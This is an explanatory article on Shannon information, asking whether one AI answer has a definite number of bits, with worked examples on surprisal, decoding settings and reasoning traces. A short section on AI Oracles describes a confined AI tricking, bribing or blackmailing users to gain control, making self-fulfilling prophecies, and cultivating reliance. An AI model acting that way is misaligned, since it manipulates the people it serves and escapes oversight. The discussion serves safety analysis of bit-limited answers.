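# Whether a single AI answer has a definite Shannon information content

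## What does Shannon information measure, and why count it in an AI's answers?

Shannon information measures, in bits, how much uncertainty a message removes. Claude Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper for engineers who needed to know how much capacity a telegraph wire or a television signal requires. File compression and the training of language models now use it too. Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI that only answers questions can do only limited harm if its answers carry little information. How good that argument is depends on what the bits count, which is easiest to see with the telegraph.

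### Sources and ensembles

Shannon divided communication into five parts. A source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal, a receiver turns it back into a message, and a destination gets it. Shannon acknowledged that many messages have meaning, but he left meaning out of the scheme because what matters to the engineer is that "the actual message is one selected from a set of possible messages". His reason was that the engineer builds a telegraph line before anyone knows which telegrams it will carry, so it must be able to carry any possible telegram.

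The set of possible messages is not enough by itself, because some messages come up much more often than others. Telegraphers exploited this long before they had a theory for it, by giving E, the most common letter in English, a single dot and Q a longer string of dots and dashes. Shannon therefore treated a source as a random process that picks its symbols with definite probabilities. A set of possible messages together with a probability for each is an *ensemble*. One of Shannon's toy sources picks among the letters A to E with probability 0.2 each. Another picks among the same five letters with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so its output has noticeably more A's. The two sources use the same alphabet but are different ensembles, so the quantities calculated from their probabilities also differ.

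### Surprisal, entropy, mutual information and capacity

The *surprisal* of a message with probability p is log2(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin has p = 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit, and a four on a fair die has p = 1/6 and a surprisal of about 2.58 bits. A two-headed coin, an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication*, always lands heads, so that result has a surprisal of zero. The logarithm makes the surprisals of independent events add up. Two flips of a fair coin, for example, have four equally likely results, each with a surprisal of 2 bits. *What is Shannon information?* (Lombardi, Holik and Vanni, 2015) defines the same quantity as the amount of information that a single event generates at the source, though it is disputed whether one message has an amount of its own.

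*Information* (So8res, 2016), a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, takes the p in the formula to be the observer's probability. If someone announces your age to you and to a stranger, the stranger learns something and you learn nothing, although you both heard the same words. People use the word "bit" for both information and data, which the article separates. Three binary digits are always 3 bits of data, since they can distinguish eight messages, but their surprisal can be anything from zero upwards. An observer who gave the sequence 101 a probability of one in a thousand gets about 10 bits from seeing it. However, no observer can expect more than 3 bits on average from three binary digits.

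That average is the *entropy*, H = Σ p log2(1/p), where the sum runs over all the messages in the ensemble. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads 99 times in 100, heads has a surprisal of about 0.014 bits and tails about 6.64 bits, and weighting each by its probability gives an entropy of only 0.081 bits. Entropy is a property of the coin rather than of any single flip, and a flip that lands tails has a surprisal about eighty times the entropy. The distinction matters less over long runs. Shannon proved that, for well-behaved sources, nearly every sufficiently long sequence has a surprisal per symbol close to the entropy. A million flips of the bent coin will almost always have a total surprisal near 81,000 bits.

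Entropy is largest when all the messages are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a good guesser needs to identify the message. Quanta Magazine gives 4.7 questions for a letter drawn at random from the English alphabet and 2.62 for letters in actual English words, because a guesser who has just seen a Q can expect a U.

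*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains once Y is known. If someone rolls a die and reports only whether the result is odd or even, the number of equally likely results falls from six to three, so the uncertainty falls by exactly 1 bit.

Shannon's own example is a noisy line. A source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and the line flips one digit in a hundred. The receiver remains uncertain about each digit by 0.081 bits, the same entropy as the bent coin, so 81 bits a second are lost and 919 are received. Counting the 990 correct digits as 990 bits would overstate the information received, because the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. By that method, a line that delivered pure noise would count as carrying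 500 bits a second, since half the digits would be right by luck, even though it conveyed no information.

The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information that any source could achieve over it: C = max I(X;Y), where the maximum is over all probability distributions for the input X. A teletype that transmits any of 32 symbols without error has a capacity of log2(32) = 5 bits per symbol, but a clerk who presses the same key all day sends no information over it, because everyone at the other end knows what is coming. Capacity depends on which inputs the channel accepts and what the channel does to them. It is the only quantity here that does not depend on how the sender behaves.

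### Why improbable messages need long codewords

A second way to understand surprisal is as a length. Shannon described a source that picks among four letters with unequal probabilities, and a code that suits it:

| Letter | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can cut an unbroken stream of digits back into letters. Shorter codewords rule out more of the others. Once A has the codeword 0, no other letter's codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible codewords. In general, a codeword of length L takes up a fraction 1/2^L of the available space. The average length is shortest when each codeword's share of the space equals the probability p of its message, and solving 1/2^L = p gives L = log2(1/p). The code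 here uses 1.75 digits per letter on average, which is exactly the entropy of the source, compared with 2 for a code that gives every letter two digits.

Probabilities are rarely exact powers of 1/2, so log2(1/p) is rarely a whole number, but a codeword must have a whole number of digits. To handle any probabilities, Shannon listed the messages from most to least probable, added up the probabilities of all those ahead of a given message, wrote the sum as a binary fraction, and kept just enough digits to distinguish it from the sums for later messages. The codeword's length is at least log2(1/p) digits and less than log2(1/p) + 1. Arithmetic coding, a later method, does much the same for a whole text at once. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that this method comes within a bit or two of the ideal length, however long the text is.

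This all assumes that the code's designer knows the distribution. If the four letters are equally frequent, the code in the table uses an average of 2.25 digits per letter, and the plain two-digit code would have been better. If the source only ever produces D, the code uses three digits per letter for a message that holds no uncertainty. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states that the expected length under arithmetic coding is at most the entropy of the true distribution, plus a penalty for the mismatch between the true and assumed distributions, plus 2 bits of overhead. For the equally frequent letters, the penalty is a quarter of a bit per letter.

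Shannon saw that the choice of distribution can be a matter of convenience. A machine that computes the digits of π has an entropy of zero because its output involves no chance, and someone who can run a second machine needs no channel to receive the digits. If a second machine is impractical, an engineer may ignore where the digits come from and build a channel that can carry any sequence of digits. Each digit then requires log2(10), or about 3.32 bits, and the digits themselves don't show whether to use this figure or zero.

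### How a language model produces an answer

The AI systems in question are mostly language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model next gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "of" 0.02. The program repeats these steps until the text is complete. Answering a question works the same way, with the user's question (the prompt) as the opening text. The model was trained on many examples of questions followed by answers, so after a question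 about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is a probable token after "Charles".

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, which is a surprisal of about 1.6 bits. The continuation "all of" has probability 0.0088 and a surprisal of about 6.8 bits. The model, prompt and decoding setting (the rule for picking a token from the probabilities) therefore fix a probability for every possible answer. Together, these probabilities form the model's *sampling distribution*.

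Researchers already use such figures to grade models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) scores language models by the ideal code length, in bits, that their probabilities imply for a set of documents, and a lower total means better prediction. The total leaves out the bits needed to store the model. That is reasonable for comparing predictions, but it means the total is the length of a message to someone who already has the same model.

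### Why anyone would limit the bits

The interest in limiting an AI's answers comes from an old AI safety proposal to confine a powerful system so that it can only answer questions. Researchers call such a system an Oracle. The confinement is meant to prevent damage by keeping the system from controlling things like machinery or bank accounts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined Oracle can still affect the world through its answers. A capable one might trick, bribe or blackmail the people who consult it into giving it more control. An Oracle can also influence events without persuading anyone. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes how a system rewarded for correct answers can have an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, since people who read a forecast may act in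 ways that make it true.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses a recent version of the proposal, the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would build theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. The paper also repeats a 2012 warning from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a system guarantees little if its aims conflict with those of its users.

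If an AI can affect the world only through its answers, though, one can try to limit how much information they carry. Suppose a lock has 1,024 equally likely combinations, and a thief gets one message from an accomplice who knows the right one. If the message must be one of eight agreed words, it can lead to at most eight different first guesses. The chance of opening the lock on the first try is then at most 8 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 1,024 without help. However the accomplice chooses the word, the three-bit message can raise the probability by at most a factor of eight. This is an *influence bound*, a proved upper limit on how much an answer can raise the probability of a belief, an act or an outcome.

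The proof is attractive for AI safety because it assumes nothing about the sender's intelligence or intentions, the two things hardest to establish about an advanced AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle, and one of their designs restricts it to a short list of permitted answers.

Repeated use weakens any such guarantee. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who follows an AI's advice some fraction of the time, and the advice can raise that fraction. In a worked example, an AI that seeks approval simply answers when sessions last fifteen rounds, but at sixteen rounds it does better by first building up the person's reliance. A limit on influence certified at the start does not account for this change. Oberman's limit is on how often the person complies, but a limit on bits per answer has the same problem if the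 person keeps receiving answers.

Entropy, mutual information and capacity describe a source or a channel. Surprisal describes a single message, but only after someone has chosen a set of possible messages and their probabilities. This is a problem for people who want to claim that a particular answer carried too few bits to have done much. Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a bridge design is sound, and the model answers "no". If the model gives that answer once in a thousand runs, its surprisal under the sampling distribution is about 10 bits. For an engineer who thought "yes" and "no" equally likely, it is 1 bit. If three in four experts would also have answered "no", it is about 0.4 bits under their probabilities. The engineer reads the same word and faces the same decision about the bridge whichever distribution is used.

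## Does one message have an amount of information of its own?

The bridge engineer's "no" has a surprisal of about 10 bits, 1 bit or 0.4 bits, depending on whose probabilities go into the formula. All three figures can be correct. Some serious thinkers argue that all three are irrelevant, because the formula is about sources and does not apply to a single word. Their reasons help explain what a statement such as "this answer carries five bits" can mean.

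### What Shannon wrote about *Finnegans Wake*

In *27 Open Problems in Kolmogorov Complexity*, a survey article for SIGACT News, Romashchenko, Shen and Zimand (2021) hold that, strictly speaking, only random variables have entropies. A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the result of rolling a die. A particular result, such as a four on the last roll, is just a number and has no entropy. They grant that it is "tempting" to say that a message with probability p contains log2(1/p) bits, because the entropy formula can be read as the expected value of log2(1/p), and an optimal code gives the message a codeword of about that length.

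They say Shannon himself gave in to the temptation in 1948, when he described James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* and Basic English, a simplified English with a vocabulary of 850 words, as two extremes of redundancy. They object that Joyce's novel is "not a random variable, just a specific string".

The original passage only partly supports the charge. Shannon was discussing redundancy, which he defined by comparing a source's entropy with the highest entropy it could have using the same symbols. A source that reaches only half the maximum has a redundancy of 50%. He put ordinary English at roughly that figure, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long, so the structure of the language determines about half of what anyone writes in it. If someone can restore a text after half its letters are deleted, the redundancy is above 50%. Basic English, which has only 850 words, is highly redundant,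 and passages grow longer when translated into it. Joyce reduced redundancy by enlarging the vocabulary.

Shannon wrote as if *Finnegans Wake* could have a redundancy, though he gave the book neither a probability nor a number of bits. In his theory, redundancy is a property of sources. Basic English is a language and so counts as a source, but *Finnegans Wake* is a single book. The charitable reading is that the book stands in for a source, namely the kind of prose Joyce was writing at the time. Shannon's assumptions allow this because he generally took his sources to be ergodic, which means that the frequencies in one endless sequence match the probabilities in the ensemble. A long novel contains enough text for a fair estimate of how often its author uses each letter and each pair of letters, but a one-word answer such as "no" is too short to show how often its source produces that word.

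Shannon came closer to the slip when he took, on his first page, the logarithm of the number of possible messages as a measure of the information produced "when one message is chosen from the set", and when he wrote that each teletype symbol represents five bits. In both cases he was treating all the choices as equally likely. Every message then has the same surprisal, which is also the average, so it makes no difference whether the number is assigned to the message or to the source. The question only matters when the probabilities are unequal, as with the bent coin. For sources in general, he described entropy as the amount of information the source generates per symbol.

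### Individual amounts or only averages

The philosopher Christopher Timpson defends the strict view in *On a Supposed Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shannon Information in Quantum Mechanics*, arguing that the quantity Shannon defined describes a source and is "not associated with individual messages". His reason is that the quantity is meant to measure how much channel capacity an engineer needs to transmit everything a source produces. Timpson allows one to say that each letter of a message carries H bits, where H is the entropy of the source, but only in a derivative sense, as a member of a long and typical sequence from that source. In that sense every letter carries the same amount, however rare it is. A flip of the bent coin would carry 0.081 bits whether it landed heads or tails, and a flip outside any long run would have no amount of information.

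Timpson can still hold that a single message conveys something, because he separates *bits* of information, which are an amount, from *pieces* of information, which are what a source produces and a receiver has to reproduce. An AI's "no" would then be a piece of information, while the amount would belong to the system that produced it. Lombardi, Fortin and López, in *Deflating the deflationary view of information*, object that Shannon's theory contains messages, not pieces of information, and that any communication engineer learns early on that messages are not information. But their objection is to the word "piece", and it doesn't give an amount of information for a single message.

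In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to base an account of knowledge on Shannon's theory. He argued that only a particular signal has content, so a theory that deals in averages can't explain what anyone learns from a single signal. He therefore added two definitions: the amount of information that a single event generates at the source, and the amount of information about that event that a single signal carries.

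Lombardi and colleagues accept that a single message has its own amount of information, but deny that Dretske had to invent this amount. If entropy is an average, the quantity it averages must already exist, and that quantity is log2(1/p), where p is the message's probability. Shannon paid little attention to it because his problem was how to transmit any message that a source might produce. Critics did find that the amounts Dretske's second definition gives for single signals do not average to the mutual information, but Lombardi and colleagues think this fault can be repaired.

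Lombardi and colleagues also raise difficulties for Timpson, who defines the amount of information by how far an ideal code could compress the source's output. The theorem behind this definition concerns messages whose length tends to infinity, so strictly it does not apply to a short message. A traditional telephone also turns sound pressure into an electrical current without any code, and it would be odd to conclude that no information passes over the line. A defender of Timpson can reply that the definition refers to what an ideal code would achieve if someone used one. Lombardi and colleagues concede that this reply is consistent, though perhaps hard for an empiricist to accept.

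The objection about short messages matters most for AI, where an answer may be a single word. On Timpson's definition, the statement that this word carries five bits is meaningless, rather than false, until someone restates it as a claim about a long series of answers from the same system.

Those who think a single message has an amount of information also think the amount is relative to how the source's states are defined, which can depend on what someone is interested in. Lombardi and colleagues use the example of a roulette wheel with 37 pockets. A gambler who bets on single numbers can treat it as a source with 37 states, and one who bets on colours can treat it as a source with three. On a fair wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green, a red number carries 5.21 bits for the first gambler and 1.04 bits for the second. The green zero carries 5.21 bits for both, because it is the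 only green number.

Lombardi and colleagues think textbooks seldom mention this relativity because it seems to imply that information is subjective. They compare it to the relativity of velocity. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are objective and measurable. The passenger has no speed without a reference point.

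The two camps disagree less than they suggest. Romashchenko and colleagues would presumably accept that an event of probability 1/32 has log2(1/p) = 5, but they object to calling the 5 the content of the message. Lombardi and colleagues do call it an amount of information, but only relative to a source. Neither side thinks a message has a Shannon amount apart from any ensemble, yet anyone who says without further explanation that an AI's answer carried only a few bits is assuming that it does.

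### The *Odyssey* in one bit

In *Randomness*, the mathematician Paul Vitányi illustrates how a message's information content depends on the ensemble. He supposes that a sender and a receiver have agreed on an ensemble of two messages: the whole of Homer's *Odyssey* and the sentence "let's go drink a beer". The sender can then transmit the *Odyssey* with a single binary digit, although Vitányi remarks that Greeks feel Homer's book contains more than that.

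One binary digit is enough because the receiver must already have both texts, including the full poem, and the digit only picks between them. The sender doesn't transmit the poem's thousands of lines because they were part of the prior agreement. The same would hold for an AI that had to choose between two long reports. If other people wrote both reports, the AI contributed only the choice, which one binary digit can record. If the AI wrote them too, a figure of one bit leaves out nearly everything it did.

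Vitányi's one bit also assumes that the two messages are equally likely. If the sender is a classicist who sends the *Odyssey* 999 times in 1,000, the poem has a surprisal of 0.0014 bits and the five-word invitation to the pub has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The same text of the *Odyssey* would have a surprisal of about 20 bits if it were one of a million equally likely books in a library.

*Dynamical systems and computable information* gives the example of the string "pane", which is a fairly uncommon word in English but the everyday word for bread in Italian. It therefore carries much less Shannon information in an Italian text than in an English one. The ensembles here are real languages, and a reader who doesn't know which language a note is in can't say which amount applies.

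Some messages clearly belong to an ensemble, a set of possible messages that each have a probability. Andrei Kolmogorov, the Soviet mathematician, found the probabilistic definition of information convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he did not see how to apply it to a novel. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) raises the same doubt about treating a book as one of a set of possible books, each with a probability. An AI system that labels thousands of X-rays "normal" or "abnormal" is much like the telegraph office, because anyone can count how often it gives each label. A forty-page plan requested once is more like the novel. Kolmogorov responded to the problem by measuring the information in a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it, which requires no ensemble.

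### Splitting an average among single answers

Surprisal measures how improbable an answer was. People usually care more about what the answer reveals about something else, such as whether a patient is ill. Mutual information measures that, but it is an average over all the answers a system might give, so getting a figure for one answer means splitting the average into a contribution from each answer.

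There is more than one way to do it, as DeWeese and Meister showed in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol* (1999). They were studying neurons and wanted to know how much a single response of a nerve cell conveys about what an animal is seeing. Write p(s) for the probability of a state s before an answer r arrives, and p(s|r) for its probability afterwards. The two main candidates are:

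- surprise(r) = Σ p(s|r) log2( p(s|r) / p(s) )
- specific information(r) = H(S) − H(S|r)

*Surprise* measures how far the answer moved the probabilities. Despite its name, it is different from the answer's surprisal. *Specific information* measures how much the answer reduced the recipient's uncertainty.

Suppose an AI screens 100 patients, 10 of whom are ill. It answers "refer" for 8 ill patients and 8 healthy ones, and "clear" for the other 84, 2 of whom are ill.

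| Answer | Patients | Chance of illness given the answer | Surprisal (bits) | Surprise (bits) | Specific information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 84 | 2.4% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| "refer" | 16 | 50% | 2.64 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Weighted average | | 10% | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Before a doctor hears "refer", the probability of illness is 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Afterwards it is 50%, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The doctor's uncertainty has risen by 0.53 bits, so the specific information is −0.53 bits. The probability of illness has risen fivefold, a change of +2.32 bits, while the probability of health has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, a change of −0.85 bits. Weighting each change by its new probability of one half gives a surprise of 0.74 bits.

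Both measures average to the mutual information, 0.17 bits, as they should, but they rank the two answers in opposite orders. By surprise, "refer" is by far the more informative answer, but by specific information it is less informative than no answer. The surprisals average to 0.63 bits, the entropy of the AI's answers, most of which is unrelated to who is ill.

DeWeese and Meister preferred specific information, even though it can be negative, because the amounts from successive steps add up to the amount for going directly from start to finish. Suppose the referred patient has a scan that shows for certain whether they are ill. The scan takes the doctor from 50% to certainty, which is 1 bit by either measure. The referral and the scan together give 1.74 bits of surprise whatever the scan finds, but going straight from 10% to certainty gives 3.32 bits if the patient is ill and 0.15 if the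 patient is healthy. The specific information from the two steps is −0.53 bits and 1 bit, which add up to 0.47 bits, all the uncertainty there was at the start.

DeWeese and Meister called the lack of additivity a serious flaw in the measure that most researchers were using, and they proved that specific information is the only additive measure. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) notes that they also proved that surprise is the only measure that is never negative. So no measure of the information in one answer can be both additive and never negative. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) attributes additivity to "accepting such 'negative information' terms".

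Bezzi (2006), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, points out that any weighted mixture of these two measures also averages to the mutual information, so there are infinitely many ways to divide it among the messages. In the screening example, an even mixture would give "refer" 0.10 bits and "clear" 0.19 bits.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion, as in an example Bezzi gives from neuroscience. A rat runs along a track with six positions while an experimenter records a place cell, a neuron that fires when the animal is in one particular position. In Bezzi's idealised version, the cell fires at a variable rate in that position and is silent everywhere else. The cell plainly encodes that position, which ranks as the most informative on three of the four measures Bezzi compares. It ranks last on specific information, because the cell's response there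 is less predictable than elsewhere. Bezzi advises picking the measure that suits the question.

Machine learning researchers have mixed up specific information and surprise. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) uses the name "information gain" for specific information and mentions a 2016 paper that used it for surprise.

Even when the ensemble is fixed, how much one answer reveals depends on the choice of measure. In the screening example, anyone who accepts the probabilities will calculate a surprisal of 2.64 bits for "refer". But the amount that "refer" conveys about the patient could be 0.74 bits, −0.53 bits or something else, depending on the measure.

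### One answer, four amounts

Surprisal is the simpler quantity, and people usually mean it when they say that an answer carries few bits. Suppose a doctor asks an AI to choose among four treatments, A, B, C and D, and it answers "C". The table below gives the surprisal of that answer under four sets of probabilities. The last column gives the entropy of each ensemble, assuming the other three treatments share the remaining probability equally.

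| Where the probabilities come from | Probability of "C" | Surprisal of "C" (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sampling distribution | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Four equally likely answers | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| A reader who expected another treatment | 0.05 | 4.3 | 1.79 |
| Trusted clinicians, who say "C" once in 1,000 cases | 0.001 | 10 | 1.59 |

The largest surprisal is more than 300 times the smallest, and no row contains an error. The model almost always answers "C" to this question, the reader thought "C" unlikely, and the clinicians hardly ever recommend it. All three can be true at once, but each figure supports a different kind of conclusion about what the answer might do.

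The entropy of an ensemble of four answers can't exceed 2 bits. This limits the average surprisal, but a single answer can have a surprisal above 2 bits, as the last two rows show. Under the clinicians' probabilities, the entropy is lower than for four equally likely answers, but the surprisal of "C" is five times as high.

The four rows share the same list of alternatives, but that list is also a choice. If the AI could also have answered "no treatment" or "more tests", and all six answers were equally likely, "C" would have a surprisal of 2.58 bits instead of 2. If the AI answers "more tests" when the ensemble contains only the four treatments, the surprisal of that answer is undefined, because it has not been given a probability.

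The list also determines which answers count as the same, as with numbers and colours at roulette. A language model might write "C", "Treatment C" or "I would recommend C", and the 0.98 in the table is the total probability of all such wordings. An *answer class* is a group of differently worded answers that have the same effect for the purpose at hand. If the model produces one exact sentence once in 100 runs, that sentence has a surprisal of 6.6 bits as a string of words and 0.03 bits as a member of its class.

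Once the alternatives and their probabilities are fixed, the surprisal is fixed too, so anyone who accepts a probability of 0.05 has to accept 4.3 bits. Someone who says that "C" carried only 0.03 bits is using the model's probabilities, while a critic who says 10 bits is using the clinicians'. The two may still agree about everything the AI wrote and what the doctor did with it.

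## Can a language model's own probabilities say how much its answer carries?

When the doctor's AI answered "C", the model's own sampling distribution gave that answer 0.03 bits, the smallest of the four figures. These probabilities are convenient because the model computes them as it writes, so nobody has to guess what a reader expected or assemble a panel of clinicians. But the same text gets different figures under different settings, which can't be identified from the text, and every answer from a deterministic model would get zero bits, even those that people act on.

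### Adding up the tokens

Suppose a forager describes a mushroom to a model and asks whether it is safe to eat. For the first token of its reply, the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Yes", 0.15 to "No" and 0.05 to "Perhaps". The sampler picks "No", and the full answer is "No, toxic".

| Token | Probability, given the text so far | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| comma | 0.50 | 1.00 |
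| "toxic" | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| marker that ends the answer | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Whole answer | 0.015 | 6.06 |

The token probabilities multiply, so their surprisals add. The sum includes the end marker. Without it, the total is 5.74 bits, which is the surprisal of the answer starting with "No, toxic", however it continues.

Only the first token separates no from yes, and it accounts for 2.74 of the 6.06 bits. The rest comes from the comma, the choice of "toxic" over "poisonous", and ending the answer there. In a long answer, small choices like these make up most of the total.

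The same letters can also come from different tokens. The model could have written "tox" and then "ic", and the forager would have seen the same word. If that route has a probability of 0.0009, the word has a total probability of 0.2509 and a surprisal of 1.995 bits instead of 2. Counting only one route can only overstate the surprisal. The number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the text, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact total is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In practice, the error is usually small. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated the totals by sampling in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023). Including the other routes changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, though by more for texts with long, complex words.

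### The same text with another prompt or another scorer

The prompt matters far more. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), a paper on detecting machine-written text, describes a "capybara problem". If someone asks a model for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist, the reply is likely to contain both "capybara" and "astrophysicist". The combination looks very improbable to anyone who scores the reply without seeing the request.

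Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, measured how much knowing the prompt affects detection. They had one model write summaries of news articles and used another, GPT2-XL, to score the summaries alongside 200 human-written texts. They measured success as the probability that a detector ranks a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. A detector that used only the average log-probability achieved 0.474 without the prompt and 0.998 with it. The design exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers supplied prompts only for the AI texts, and each prompt contained the article to be summarised.

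Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, avoided that problem by scoring 10,000 fixed answers with and without their prompts. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same collection of texts, the average surprisal was 223.0 without the prompt and 125.7 with it, a reduction of 44%. (The unit is about 1.44 bits if the logarithms are natural, as they usually are.) The choice of model matters as much. With the prompts supplied, the same answers had an average surprisal of 246.4 under SmolLM2, a small model, and 138.0 under a version of it trained further on this collection, which is also 44% lower.

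Compression shows the same effect in stored bits. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations by arithmetic coding, using probabilities from the model Mistral-7B. The compressed text took up 0.18 of its nominal size, which is the size it would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. The ratio fell to 0.09 with a small add-on trained on conversations about the same topic, and was 0.13 with an add-on for the wrong topic. With gzip, a general-purpose compressor, it was 0.77. For a 200-token answer and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the nominal size is about 3,000 bits, so these ratios correspond to roughly 540, 270, 390 and 2,300 bits.

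The choice of scorer can change which of two kinds of text appears to hold more information. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a 2026 paper on "humanizing" machine text, compressed human texts with gzip to 0.541 of their size and machine texts to only 0.587, so the machine texts seemed to hold more information per character. But the machine texts were easier for GPT-2 to predict, at about 4.9 bits per token against 5.3 for the human texts. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), which used other texts, found that machine writing was more compressible than human writing, increasingly so as the texts got longer.

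### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

Even with the model and the prompt fixed, the operator can change the probabilities. A model first computes a score z for every token, and a setting called the *temperature*, T, determines how sharply the probabilities favour high scores. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the formula:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_w / T), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

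At T = 1 these are the model's unmodified probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of them to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Many systems also truncate the distribution. With a cut-off of 0.9, for example, the program keeps tokens in order of probability, highest first, until their probabilities total at least 0.9, then discards the rest and rescales. The table shows how these settings change the probabilities for the first token of the forager's answer.

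| Setting | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Surprisal of "No" (bits) | Entropy of the first token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.594 | 0.257 | 1.96 | 1.36 |
| T = 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.88 |
| T = 1, cut off at 0.9 | 0.842 | 0.158 | 2.66 | 0.63 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.962 | 0.034 | 4.89 | 0.25 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but raises the surprisal of "No", because the less likely answer becomes even less likely. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that entropy rose with temperature in all six combinations of two personas and three airports in an experiment on travel destinations. The model gave "Perhaps" a probability of 0.05, but the truncation cut-off removes it, so an answer that starts with "Perhaps" has a probability of zero and no finite surprisal.

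*Greedy decoding*, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always picks the most probable token. Every prompt then has only one possible answer, with a probability of 1 and a surprisal of zero bits. In the forager's case, that answer starts with "Yes".

Real systems do not quite reach this limit. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Because computers round the results of additions, a different order can give a different total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can decide which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice.

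A blog post, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The entropy of that sample can't exceed log2(80), or 6.3 bits. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt produced the same greedy output when run alone and in three kinds of batch, but in a batch of eight the text differed from token 58 onwards. Higher numerical precision can greatly reduce this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports greedy runs of a reasoning model on a set of maths problems under several hardware and software configurations. The outputs diverged on more than 90% of the problems with a common 16-bit number format, but on 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

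These few bits come from other people's traffic. An observer who knew the whole batch could compute the output exactly, so the answer would still carry zero bits for that observer. Ordinary sampling is similar, because software usually generates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone with the seed can reproduce the draw. The model's own distribution therefore already describes the uncertainty of an observer who knows the model, the prompt and the settings but not the seed.

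### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, or *trace*, before they answer, and users often see only the answer. The answer's probability is then an average over all the traces the model might have written. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes it as

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, trace), where the sum runs over all traces.

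Suppose that in 98% of traces the model's reasoning identifies the mushroom as an edible species, and the model then answers "No" with a probability of 0.001. In the other 2%, the reasoning includes a detail that points to a poisonous lookalike, and the model answers "No" with a probability of 0.995. The overall probability of "No" is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.995, or about 0.021, which gives a surprisal of 5.6 bits. Given a trace that includes the detail, the surprisal of "No" is 0.007 bits. If the model would say "No" with a probability of 0.15 when it answers without reasoning, the surprisal in that case is 2.74 bits.

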